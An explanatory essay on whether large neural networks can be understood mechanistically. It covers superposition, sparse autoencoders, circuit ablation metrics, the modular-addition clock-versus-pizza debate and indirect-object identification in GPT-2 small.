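# Can Large Neural Networks Be Understood Mechanistically? The Case That It Takes Only Time, People and Imagination

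## Neural networks, their parts, and the claim in dispute

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research in which researchers try to explain what a trained neural network computes by finding its parts and working out how they act together. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), contrasts this with behavioural study, which looks only at which outputs follow which inputs. Researchers have explained some small networks mechanistically, and parts of large ones, but they disagree about why they have not got further. Some say the field has lacked time, people and ideas, and that with more of these, researchers would come to understand even the largest networks. Others think the goal is out of reach, or the wrong goal.

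### Weights, activations and layers

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic on lists of numbers. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results along with one constant, and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice of function, the ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, suppose a neuron has weights 0.5, −1 and 3 and a constant of −1. On the inputs 2, 0 and 1, its total is 1 + 0 + 3 − 1 = 3, so it outputs 3. On the inputs 0, 4 and 1, its total is −2, so it outputs zero. A neuron's output is called its activation. Activations vary with the input, while the weights are fixed after training. A layer is a group of neurons that receive the same numbers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs.

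A neural network's weights come from training rather than being set by hand. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how this works for a language model. Developers start with random weights and have the model predict the next word of a text, trillions of times. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more likely. This lowers the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. The developers choose the data and the training procedure, but the adjustments determine what method the network ends up using.

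Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token position, the residual stream. Every layer adds two things to that list:

residual stream after the layer = residual stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes a "query" at one position and a "key" at each position it can draw on, multiplies the query with each key to get a score, and turns the scores into shares that sum to one. It then moves information from those positions to the query's position in proportion to their shares. In "The cat drank because it was thirsty", a head working at "it" could move information from "cat".

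The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately and contains the neurons that the dispute is mostly about. Each neuron computes its activation from a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, then adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by that activation, back to the stream. Because attention and MLPs only add to the stream, its final value is the starting list plus everything the layers added, so researchers can ask what each part contributed.

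*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model. The neuron pushes the output toward the word "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. Its activation is negative in both cases. In many recent models, an MLP neuron multiplies two weighted sums, so its activation can be positive or negative, and the two signs push the output in opposite directions. Some researchers therefore count each sign as a separate signal, called a neuron pole.

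### Why the weights are not an explanation

A model's weights are, in one sense, a complete description of it, because anyone who has them could redo every multiplication and get the same answer. For today's advanced models, the weights fill a file measured in terabytes, as Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott note in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025).

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France and records all the arithmetic that leads to "Paris". The record contains billions of steps, but it doesn't show which steps mattered, what the numbers stood for, or how the model would have answered a differently worded question. Mechanistic understanding means being able to explain these things by identifying which internal parts produce the behaviour and by what steps.

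Researchers can read any number in the network, change it, and run the model again. They can also record activations on one prompt and paste them into a run on another. If pasting from the France prompt into a question about Italy changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", the pasted activations carried information about the country. But such results need careful interpretation. Quanta Magazine reports cases where researchers had strong evidence that a model stored a concept in one place, yet could still alter the model's knowledge of it by making changes somewhere else.

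### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents internally. It often corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across many activations. The standard example uses the lists of numbers that language models assign to words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". Some pattern in those numbers tracks gender and another tracks royalty. Before calling something a feature, Barez and colleagues require not just a correlation but also that strengthening or suppressing it changes the related behaviour. They caution that even a direction that controls a model's refusals may not be the only way the model represents refusal.

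Many neurons do not appear to stand for a single feature, which makes networks harder to understand. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several things that appear unrelated is called polysemantic. Knowing that such a neuron is active tells an observer little about the input.

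The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by using overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data to see when this happens. Some of the networks had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. These networks kept only the two most important features when the features were often present, but began to store the others too when each feature was rare.

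Three features in two dimensions show how this works. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. Feature A could have the direction (1, 0), B (−0.5, 0.87) and C (−0.5, −0.87). The network stores the sum of the directions of the features present. To read a feature, it multiplies each stored number by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the two products.

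| Features present | Stored pair | Read-out for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is present, the read-outs for B and C are −0.5 when they should be zero. This error, called interference, occurs because the directions overlap. Because it is negative, the ReLU removes it and the recovery is perfect. When A and B are both present, each is recovered at half strength. When all three are present, the directions cancel, so the information is lost.

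So the scheme is worthwhile only if features seldom occur together. If each is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together on about 0.7% of inputs. If each is present half the time, that rises to 50%. Elhage and colleagues also show that without the ReLU or something like it, storing extra features is never worthwhile, because the interference stays in the answer.

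The triangle also accounts for polysemantic neurons. If we treat the two stored numbers as two neurons, the first changes when any of the three features appears, and the second changes when B or C appears. Neither neuron has a single meaning, although the network as a whole distinguishes the features well enough.

Whether large language models use superposition is unsettled. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it, because they can arise in other ways. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with one neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common kinds of input, each with a different correct next word. If the neuron turns on for one kind only, the model gets that kind right and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it turns on for two kinds, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is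 ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two kinds of input, but this isn't superposition, because nothing in the network distinguishes one from the other.

Researchers who accept superposition need some way to recover the hidden directions, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) became their main tool. It is a second network, trained on the first one's activations. Bricken and colleagues applied it to a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. In the run they studied most closely, the autoencoder had a list of 4,096 directions, eight times the number of neurons, and it learned to rewrite each set of 512 activations as a weighted sum of a few of them:

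activations ≈ constant + strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

Training penalised two things, the error in the rebuilt activations and the total of the strengths. The second penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so only a few directions account for any one input. The stored pairs from the triangle above lie mostly along three spokes, so an autoencoder with room for three directions would, with luck, learn one direction per spoke. In a real model, nobody knows the right directions beforehand. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features researchers extract this way may be illusory or play no causal part in what the model does.

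### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a set of connected features or neurons that together carry out an identifiable computation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) popularised the idea in *Zoom In*, which traced connections inside an image-recognition network one weight at a time. They found that the network recognised cars by combining wheels and windows, and dogs' heads by combining eyes, snout, fur and tongue. In language models, some researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces a skill across many prompts, while others trace how a model reached one answer to one prompt. Most current methods explain the choice of a single token, and behaviour that unfolds over a long response is much harder to trace.

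To check that a part does what a circuit diagram implies, researchers use ablation, which means removing the part or overwriting its activation and seeing what changes. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* describes a scene-classification network in which one unit responded to snow. When the experimenters set that unit to zero, accuracy on the category "ski resort" fell by 9–10%.

The same test also works on many neurons at once. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some blocks of its MLP neurons (its "experts") on any given token. The loss rose by 2.9%. According to inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the team kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and left one always-active expert intact. This narrows down where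 to look in this one model, but someone still has to explain what the 320 neurons do.

Ablation can also make a part look unimportant when the intact model relies on it. In some models, after researchers switched a part off, other parts changed their behaviour and took over its function.

### The optimistic case in four premises

With these terms in hand, the case for optimism comes down to four premises:

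1. An account of the network that humans can understand exists.
2. No theorem or law of nature prevents people from finding it.
3. Attempts so far have failed because the field has had too little time, too few people and too few ideas.
4. More time, people and ideas would be enough.

None of the optimists sets out the case in exactly these steps. Quintin Pope made an early version of it in 2021, drawing on findings from neuroscience. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) expects that better approaches can be found. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the field misread its own evidence and that networks are far more legible than it believed. The optimists also disagree with one another. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Potts considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. On the other side, Hendrycks and Hiscott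 argue in their AI Frontiers essay that the mechanistic approach is misguided for systems this complex.

The premises can fail separately. A network might compute with concepts for which people have no words, a possibility that Barez and colleagues take seriously, and then (1) would be doubtful however large the field grew. Or a good account might exist but be impossible to find by any practical search, in which case (2) would fail but (1) would not. The survey calls the field's present difficulties "open challenges but not fundamental barriers", which is an informed judgement in favour of (2) but not a proof.

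The weakest step is from (3) to (4), because (4) does not follow from (3). A shortage of researchers could fully explain why nobody has yet understood a large language model. Even so, a field ten times the size might succeed, or it might meet an obstacle that nobody can see yet.

Premise (4) also needs to specify how much "more" means. If there is no upper limit, the premise adds little to (1) and (2), because if an account exists and nothing prevents people from finding it, enough work and insight would presumably uncover it. If the premise gives a figure, such as ten years and several thousand researchers, it becomes a forecast that could be wrong even if the other three premises are true.

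## What would count as understanding a large network

Premise (4), that more time, people and ideas would be enough, also leaves the goal undefined. Researchers can already predict some of what large language models do, but nobody can write one out as a readable program. Understanding could mean either of these or something in between, and whether it is achievable depends on which one people mean. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) argues that researchers rarely specify their objective, which leaves unclear what a valid explanation would be.

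### Four possible goals

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, study how GPT-2, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The right answer is "Mary". Here are four things that understanding could mean, from the least demanding to the most:

1. Predicting one behaviour. Someone knows that the model will pick the name that has appeared only once. They can learn this by trying many sentences, without looking inside the model.
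2. Explaining one behaviour by its parts. Someone can say which attention heads register that "John" occurs twice, which ones copy "Mary" to the output, and what information passes between them.
3. Explaining most of the loss. Someone has an account of the parts that covers ordinary text in general. A model reduced to what the account describes would predict the next word almost as well as the original.
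4. Writing the whole network as readable pseudocode, which is a program in near-plain language. Someone could follow it by hand for any input, and each step would correspond to something the network does.

Reaching goal 3 does not guarantee goal 2 for the behaviour someone cares about. The loss is an average over all text, so an account could explain 99% of it and still leave out something the model does once in a million words.

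Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, drew a simpler distinction in a comment on Pope's 2021 essay. He used "ersatz" interpretability to mean finding clues, such as good evidence that a model is detecting a curve in a picture, and "real" interpretability to mean understanding what a model does, how and why, from top to bottom. He expected clues to be somewhat useful even with very capable systems, and proposed training a separate detector for every word in the dictionary, so that one would react when the model was processing something about blueberries, for example. He worried that progress toward top-to-bottom understanding would stall at some point.

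Pope replied that these are points on one spectrum, because a huge number of factors determine what a model does, and a better explanation covers more of them in a form people can grasp and use for prediction. If he is right, collecting clues is already progress towards goal 4. Another commenter suggested that the difference might not be just one of degree, because clues concern what a model typically does, whereas real understanding should hold up in the worst case. Pope answered that interpretability probably has several correlated components, and that worst-case reliability is probably the most important. This answer weakens his case for a single spectrum, because if one component can improve without the others, a field could make steady progress on typical behaviour and very little on the worst case.

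Even people who aim for goal 4 find it hard to define. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao sets the goal of fully understanding how networks work, but concedes that "full understanding" has no watertight definition. One commenter on the essay thought it unattainable if it means that a person can answer any question about the model unaided, because models absorb so much of the world's detail. Allowing plenty of time for each question doesn't remove the problem, since the person must still rule out hidden structure that would invalidate the answer. If a well-supported but fallible answer is enough, the commenter saw little difference between the ambitious programme and the pragmatic one, which uses partial knowledge to solve specific problems.

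### A definition from the philosophy of science

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define the explanations the field seeks as model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A "model-level" explanation is about the network, not the software around it. A language model only produces probabilities for the next token. A chatbot also needs a rule for choosing a token, and it may use a search engine or several models. Someone who explains a chatbot's answer by reading the reasoning it wrote out is explaining the whole system of network and software.

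"Ontic" means that the explanation refers to things that exist in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of explaining a pen's fall from a desk by saying that the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. This explanation has steps, but it isn't ontic because there is no aether. It is harder to tell whether a feature in a network is real, and they acknowledge that there may be no clear test. They fall back on the well-known argument that a scientific theory's repeated success with new predictions would be a miracle if the theory were not at least roughly true.

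A causal-mechanistic explanation gives an unbroken chain of steps from cause to effect. For example, heating a metal rod makes its atoms vibrate more, which increases the average distance between them and so lengthens the rod. Saying that all metals expand when heated cites a law but gives no steps. Correlations and purposes don't qualify either, so "this attention head is there to help with grammar" would not count, even if it were true.

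The last term, "falsifiable", means that the explanation makes testable predictions, as *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) explains. For example, if a certain head copies "Mary" to the output, overwriting its activation should make the model less likely to answer "Mary".

### Matching the answers or matching the steps

Suppose a network takes a whole number n and outputs the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Given 4, it outputs 10. It might keep a running total, getting 1, 3, 6 and then 10. Or it might multiply n by n + 1 and halve the result, getting 20 and then 10. If the network has been right on every number tried so far, both explanations fit its outputs, so both have what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness.

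They also want explanatory faithfulness, which means that the steps of the explanation match the steps inside the network. In their formal definition, an explanation predicts the activations at each layer, and it is explanatorily faithful to the extent that these match the real activations over some range of inputs. Researchers could test the two explanations of the sum by interfering with the network. If the network keeps a running total, replacing the total of 6 with 0 just before the last step should change the answer from 10 to 4. If the network multiplies, they won't find a running total to replace.

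The difference also matters for untested inputs. A network that adds one number per layer will give wrong answers once n exceeds the number of layers, while one that multiplies may still give the right answer.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi place this among three levels of analysis that David Marr, a vision scientist, set out in 1982. The computational level concerns what a system works out and why, which here is the sum of the numbers up to n. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure and how the system represents the quantities involved, and the running total and the multiplication differ at this level. The implementation level concerns how the hardware carries out the procedure. Anyone who has a network's weights already has the implementation, so people mostly lack the algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to be "runnable", meaning pseudocode detailed enough for someone to turn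 into a working program. Goal 4 is to have such an explanation for an entire network.

Faithful steps are not enough either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every circuit is a perfectly faithful interpretation of itself, but not a very useful one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks for three things: faithfulness, legibility (a researcher can read the explanation and notice when something is off) and coverage (it works beyond the examples that led to it). Any two are insufficient. A network's weights are faithful and cover every input, but people can't read them. A careful trace of one prompt may be faithful and readable but fail on the next prompt. "It picks the most likely next word" is readable and applies to every input, but doesn't explain how the network picks the word.

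These requirements also trade off against each other. Researchers can make an SAE's features look cleaner by increasing the penalty that limits how many are active at once, but the SAE may then lose information that the network relies on.

### Limits that come with the definition

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw several limits from their own account, one of which is that the best explanation depends on its purpose. A rough explanation may be enough to steer a model, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs far more precision. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob, a researcher in the field: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." They add that someone also has to choose how to measure precision. More precision is not always better, because an explanation at maximum precision would reproduce the network's noise too.

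The best explanation also depends on the concepts and assumptions people start with. Researchers who use an SAE assume that features are rarely active and that each corresponds to a direction. If part of the network works differently, the SAE will still produce a list of directions, and researchers may not be able to tell from the list that their assumptions were wrong.

"Model-level" explanations are also limited to a single network, while people interact with a system that may run the network in a loop or have many agents work together. Even complete pseudocode for a network might therefore not explain what a group of AI agents does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a flock of birds or a marketplace, which someone can fail to understand despite knowing a lot about each bird or trader. They describe the restriction to single networks as a historical accident and see room for a separate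 field that explains whole systems.

Finally, it may not be possible to derive high-level explanations from low-level ones. Physicists do not generally know whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from those of particle physics, and a catalogue of a model's features might similarly not be enough to answer broader questions about it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think this problem can be overcome.

They conclude that no general method could find, for every network and every kind of data, an explanation that is best for all purposes. This counts against treating "full understanding" as a single fixed target. People might still be able to reach a target once they have chosen one, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that even this depends on explanatory optimism, the unproven conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms these networks learn.

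### Measuring completeness

To find out how much an explanation covers, researchers usually keep what it describes, ablate the rest, and see how much of the model's performance survives. For tools such as SAEs, which rebuild activations, Barez and colleagues give a formula for the share of the loss recovered. The same sum works for circuits:

loss recovered = (ablated loss − loss with the explanation) ÷ (ablated loss − original loss)

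Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0. Ablating one layer raises the loss to 6.0, while replacing the layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them raises it only to 2.2. The reconstruction avoids 3.8 of the 4.0 increase, so the SAE's score is 95%.

The 95% figure depends on how much damage the ablation does. The same SAE would score 98% if a harsher ablation raised the loss to 12.0, and 90% if a gentler one raised it only to 4.0. The missing 5% may also matter more than it seems, since it would equal the model's whole advantage over a much smaller one if that smaller model also had a loss of 2.2.

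The choice of ablation can change what a circuit has to explain. Researchers can set an activation to zero, replace it with its average over many prompts, or paste in its value from a different prompt. Averaging over sentences like the one about John and Mary removes what varies between them, such as the names, but keeps what they share, such as the fact that a name should come next. So a circuit that passes this test explains why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John", but not why it predicts a name at all. Gao's team averages over all the model's training text instead, which is a somewhat stricter test.

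Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. When they tested known circuits, seemingly minor changes to the procedure greatly altered the scores. A published score therefore reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit, and scores from different studies are hard to compare.

Researchers test whether a circuit is sufficient by ablating everything outside it, and whether it is necessary by ablating only the circuit. If a model completes 90% of such sentences correctly, and 81% with only the circuit active, sufficiency is 81 ÷ 90, or 90%. If it completes 18% correctly with the circuit ablated, necessity is 1 − (18 ÷ 90), or 80%. A circuit may be sufficient but look unnecessary because other parts take over when it is ablated. It may also be necessary only because nearly everything the model does relies on it, so Barez and colleagues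 also recommend checking the effect on unrelated behaviours and comparing the circuit with random sets of parts of the same size.

Causal scrubbing is a more demanding test. Researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. For example, if a head encodes only the position of the repeated name, its activation from any other sentence with the repeated name in the same position should work equally well. If the model performs worse after the swap, the head was doing something else too. The most rigorous version of the method treats every path through the network separately. Because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, Miller and colleagues think this version is often impractical.

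Gao writes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures he and his colleagues can think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He thinks this leaves plenty of room for measurable progress. It is also a reason to be careful with claims that a network is, say, 80% understood, since the figure would be zero on a strict enough test.

Another approach is to test whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do on new inputs. If they guess correctly 60% of the time without it and 85% with it, the explanation improves their accuracy by 25 percentage points. Such studies are expensive, and an explanation that helps a specialist may be opaque to everyone else. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise value success on data that nobody had when the explanation was made, including inputs that researchers seek out to break it. Such strict tests are warranted because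 two studies they cite explained how the same model performs the same task, and both explanations appeared valid even though they proposed contradictory mechanisms.

### How an explanation can score 95% and still fail

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to flag suspicious payments, and researchers test it on 1,000 payments. Of these, 900 are ordinary, and the network approves them all. The other 100 are large payments to new recipients. The network flags 50 of these and approves the 50 whose reference line contains the word "invoice".

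The researchers find a circuit that detects large amounts and new recipients, and they conclude that the network flags large payments to new recipients. They then ablate the rest of the network by replacing its activations with their averages, and run the circuit alone. The circuit approves the 900 ordinary payments and flags the other 100.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Circuit agrees with the full network, all payments | 950 of 1,000 (95%) |
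| Necessity: flags that disappear when the circuit is ablated | 50 of 50 (100%) |
| Sufficiency: flagged payments that the circuit alone also flags | 50 of 50 (100%) |
| Circuit agrees with the full network, large payments to new recipients | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Circuit agrees with the full network, those with "invoice" | 0 of 50 (0%) |

The explanation misses a second mechanism, which reads the reference line and cancels the flag. A fraudster would most want to know about this part of the network. The necessity and sufficiency tests don't reveal it because the researchers ran them only on payments the network flagged, where the second mechanism was inactive.

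The 95% is even weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. Predicting that the network approves everything would also be right about 950 of the 1,000 payments, and that prediction describes no mechanism. On large payments to new recipients, the circuit predicts the network's decision no better than a coin toss.

In this example the data contains the failures, and anyone who looked through the 50 disagreements would soon notice the word they share. But if the word that cancels the flag appeared in only one payment in a million, a random test of 1,000 payments would miss it 99.9% of the time, and in those cases the explanation would score 100%. Real circuits can have gaps like this. Barez and colleagues warn that parts outside a circuit may handle edge cases, and *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a minimal explanation may leave out variables that matter only on rare inputs.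 To find the missing mechanism, the researchers would have to search for payments on which the circuit and the full network disagree, or work out what the parts they ablated were doing.

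## Which networks have been explained so far, and how completely

In the bank example, a second mechanism could stay hidden because nobody can try every possible payment. The most complete explanation of a trained network avoids this problem because that network has only 12,769 possible inputs, and researchers can try them all.

### Modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 70 plus 60 is 130, so the answer is 17. This is addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. The network has four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and roughly 227,000 weights. The researchers trained it on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

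At first the network only memorised its training questions. After about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on the other questions rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues found regular waves throughout the trained weights. The network places each number on several circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number n sits at the point (cos wn, sin wn), where w = 2πk/113, so counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle k times. The network relies on the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

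The algorithm has four steps:

1. Look up where a and b sit on each circle.
2. Combine the two angles by multiplying and adding:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. For each candidate answer c, turn back by c's angle:
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)
4. Add up the results from the five circles. The candidate with the highest total is the answer.

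This works because a cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at a whole number of turns. For the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so the cosine for every circle is 1.

On the circle with frequency 14, for example, 70 sits at 242.1° and 60 at 156.1°. The two angles add up to 398.2°, which is the same as 38.2°, the position of 17. The network has cosines and sines instead of angles, so it uses the first formula in step 2. That gives (−0.468 × −0.914) − (−0.884 × 0.405) = 0.786, which is the cosine of 38.2°.

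A single circle would not be reliable. The table shows how three candidate answers score for 70 + 60 if every circle counts equally, although the trained network weights the circles somewhat differently.

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

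On the first circle alone, 25 scores almost as well as 17, so a little noise could reverse their order, but the other circles separate them.

Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation by replacing or removing parts of the network and measuring the loss. If the explanation is right, the output should depend on only ten directions in the MLP's activations, a sine and a cosine for each circle.

| Change to the network | Loss |
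|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with wave formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the final scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |
| For comparison: guess at random among 113 answers | 4.73 |

Removing the ten directions made the network perform worse than chance, while removing everything else slightly improved its performance, so what the explanation leaves out was mostly noise. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it.

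The explanation comes close to goal 4, a readable program whose steps match the network's, but it is not perfect. The five waves account for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and 79 neurons do not fit a single frequency well.

By tracking the five frequencies during training, Nanda and colleagues saw the circuit form gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400, which test results alone did not show. Accuracy on new questions jumped only afterwards, as the network lost what it had memorised. The researchers report that the analysis took a great deal of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task.

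### Clock or pizza

Other networks may solve the same problem differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed to treat every position alike. Both learned the task and placed numbers on circles. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the first used the algorithm above, which they named the clock, and that the second used a different one, which they named the pizza.

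In the pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 7 + 9 all come to 4, and the midpoints of all three pairs lie on the line through 2 and 8. So a network can get the answer by finding the line nearest the midpoint. The regions nearest each line look like pizza slices. This method needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, whereas the clock algorithm needs multiplication, which attention can supply.

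For one circle, the two algorithms give candidate c these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. When they are opposite each other, the factor is zero and their midpoint is the centre, whatever their sum. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8. Several circles make up for this, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The fixed-attention network got 32.8% of questions right with one circle left in place and 91.4% with three.

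Researchers can also use the extra factor to tell the algorithms apart. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula for about 75%.

Zhong and colleagues also trained many more transformers with varying attention and width, and the results are more troubling for optimists. Of the networks that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer arranged the numbers in circles, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left to analyze later. So the two explanations covered only a minority of the networks that solved even this simple task.

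Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) have since challenged the distinction between clock and pizza networks in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded trained networks of both kinds that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the neurons that share a frequency, and studied the input to each group as a whole. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the same disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts. The researchers concluded that both networks use the same algorithm and that the clock algorithm, although possible in theory, does not arise in practice.

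*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) had already proposed a common algorithm for such networks. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, a classical method for recovering a number from its remainders after several divisions. According to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, the paper also describes first-layer neurons with simpler waves than Nanda and colleagues used.

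The question is still open. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applied one of the original tests, which measures how little a network's score for the right answer depends on the difference between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues had reported results of 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network. The new networks all had results between 0.976 and 0.990, which strongly suggests clocks. However, a high result may not be enough to identify a clock, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found networks that keep the two numbers' positions separate, and in these the difference hardly matters either. A good fit to the waves used to describe a clock is also not enough, because *Grokking Can Be Steered* shows that those waves can account for 81% of the variation in an artificial pizza.

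Nearly four years after the first explanation, researchers agree on the circles and on the general form of the answer, but not on how the network combines the two numbers. The dispute matters for explaining the network faithfully, though not for predicting its answers. It also shows that an explanation can pass strict ablation tests and still need revision.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

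GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, over 500 times as many as the modular-addition network, and it learned from ordinary text. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" in sentences like the earlier one about John buying flowers. Across many such sentences, the model gives the right name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time.

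Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. They replaced one attention head's output with its value on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along one route, such as the direct route to the final scores. If the model's preference for "Mary" dropped, that route mattered. After finding the heads that mattered in this way, they looked for the heads that influenced them, and so on back towards the input.

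The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before. A second group carries this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes a third group, the name movers, attend less to "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit also includes heads that make the right answer less likely, which may keep the model from being overconfident.

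With everything outside the circuit ablated, the gap between the scores for the two names was 87% of the full model's. Wang and colleagues then tested whether the circuit was complete by removing some of its heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit contains everything relevant, both should get worse by the same amount. Both did when the heads were chosen at random. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging choice of heads, the circuit and the model differed by 3.09, which is 87% of the normal gap of 3.56 between the two names.

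Backup heads can make a circuit hard to complete. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They did not explain the role of the MLPs, although the model could not do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer were disabled.

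The circuit led researchers to predict correctly that repeating the other name as well would confuse the model, because the model relies on noticing which name is repeated. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what happens inside the model in these cases.

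This explanation covers one sentence pattern in a model that was already small for its time. In a first look at the next larger version, GPT-2 medium, the researchers again found a few heads that directly affected the answer. But some did not attend to either name, which suggests a more complicated mechanism.

### Training networks to be readable

Another approach is to build networks that are easier to explain. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to trace.

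They set 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an automatic procedure searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when the rest of the network was held at its average activations. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

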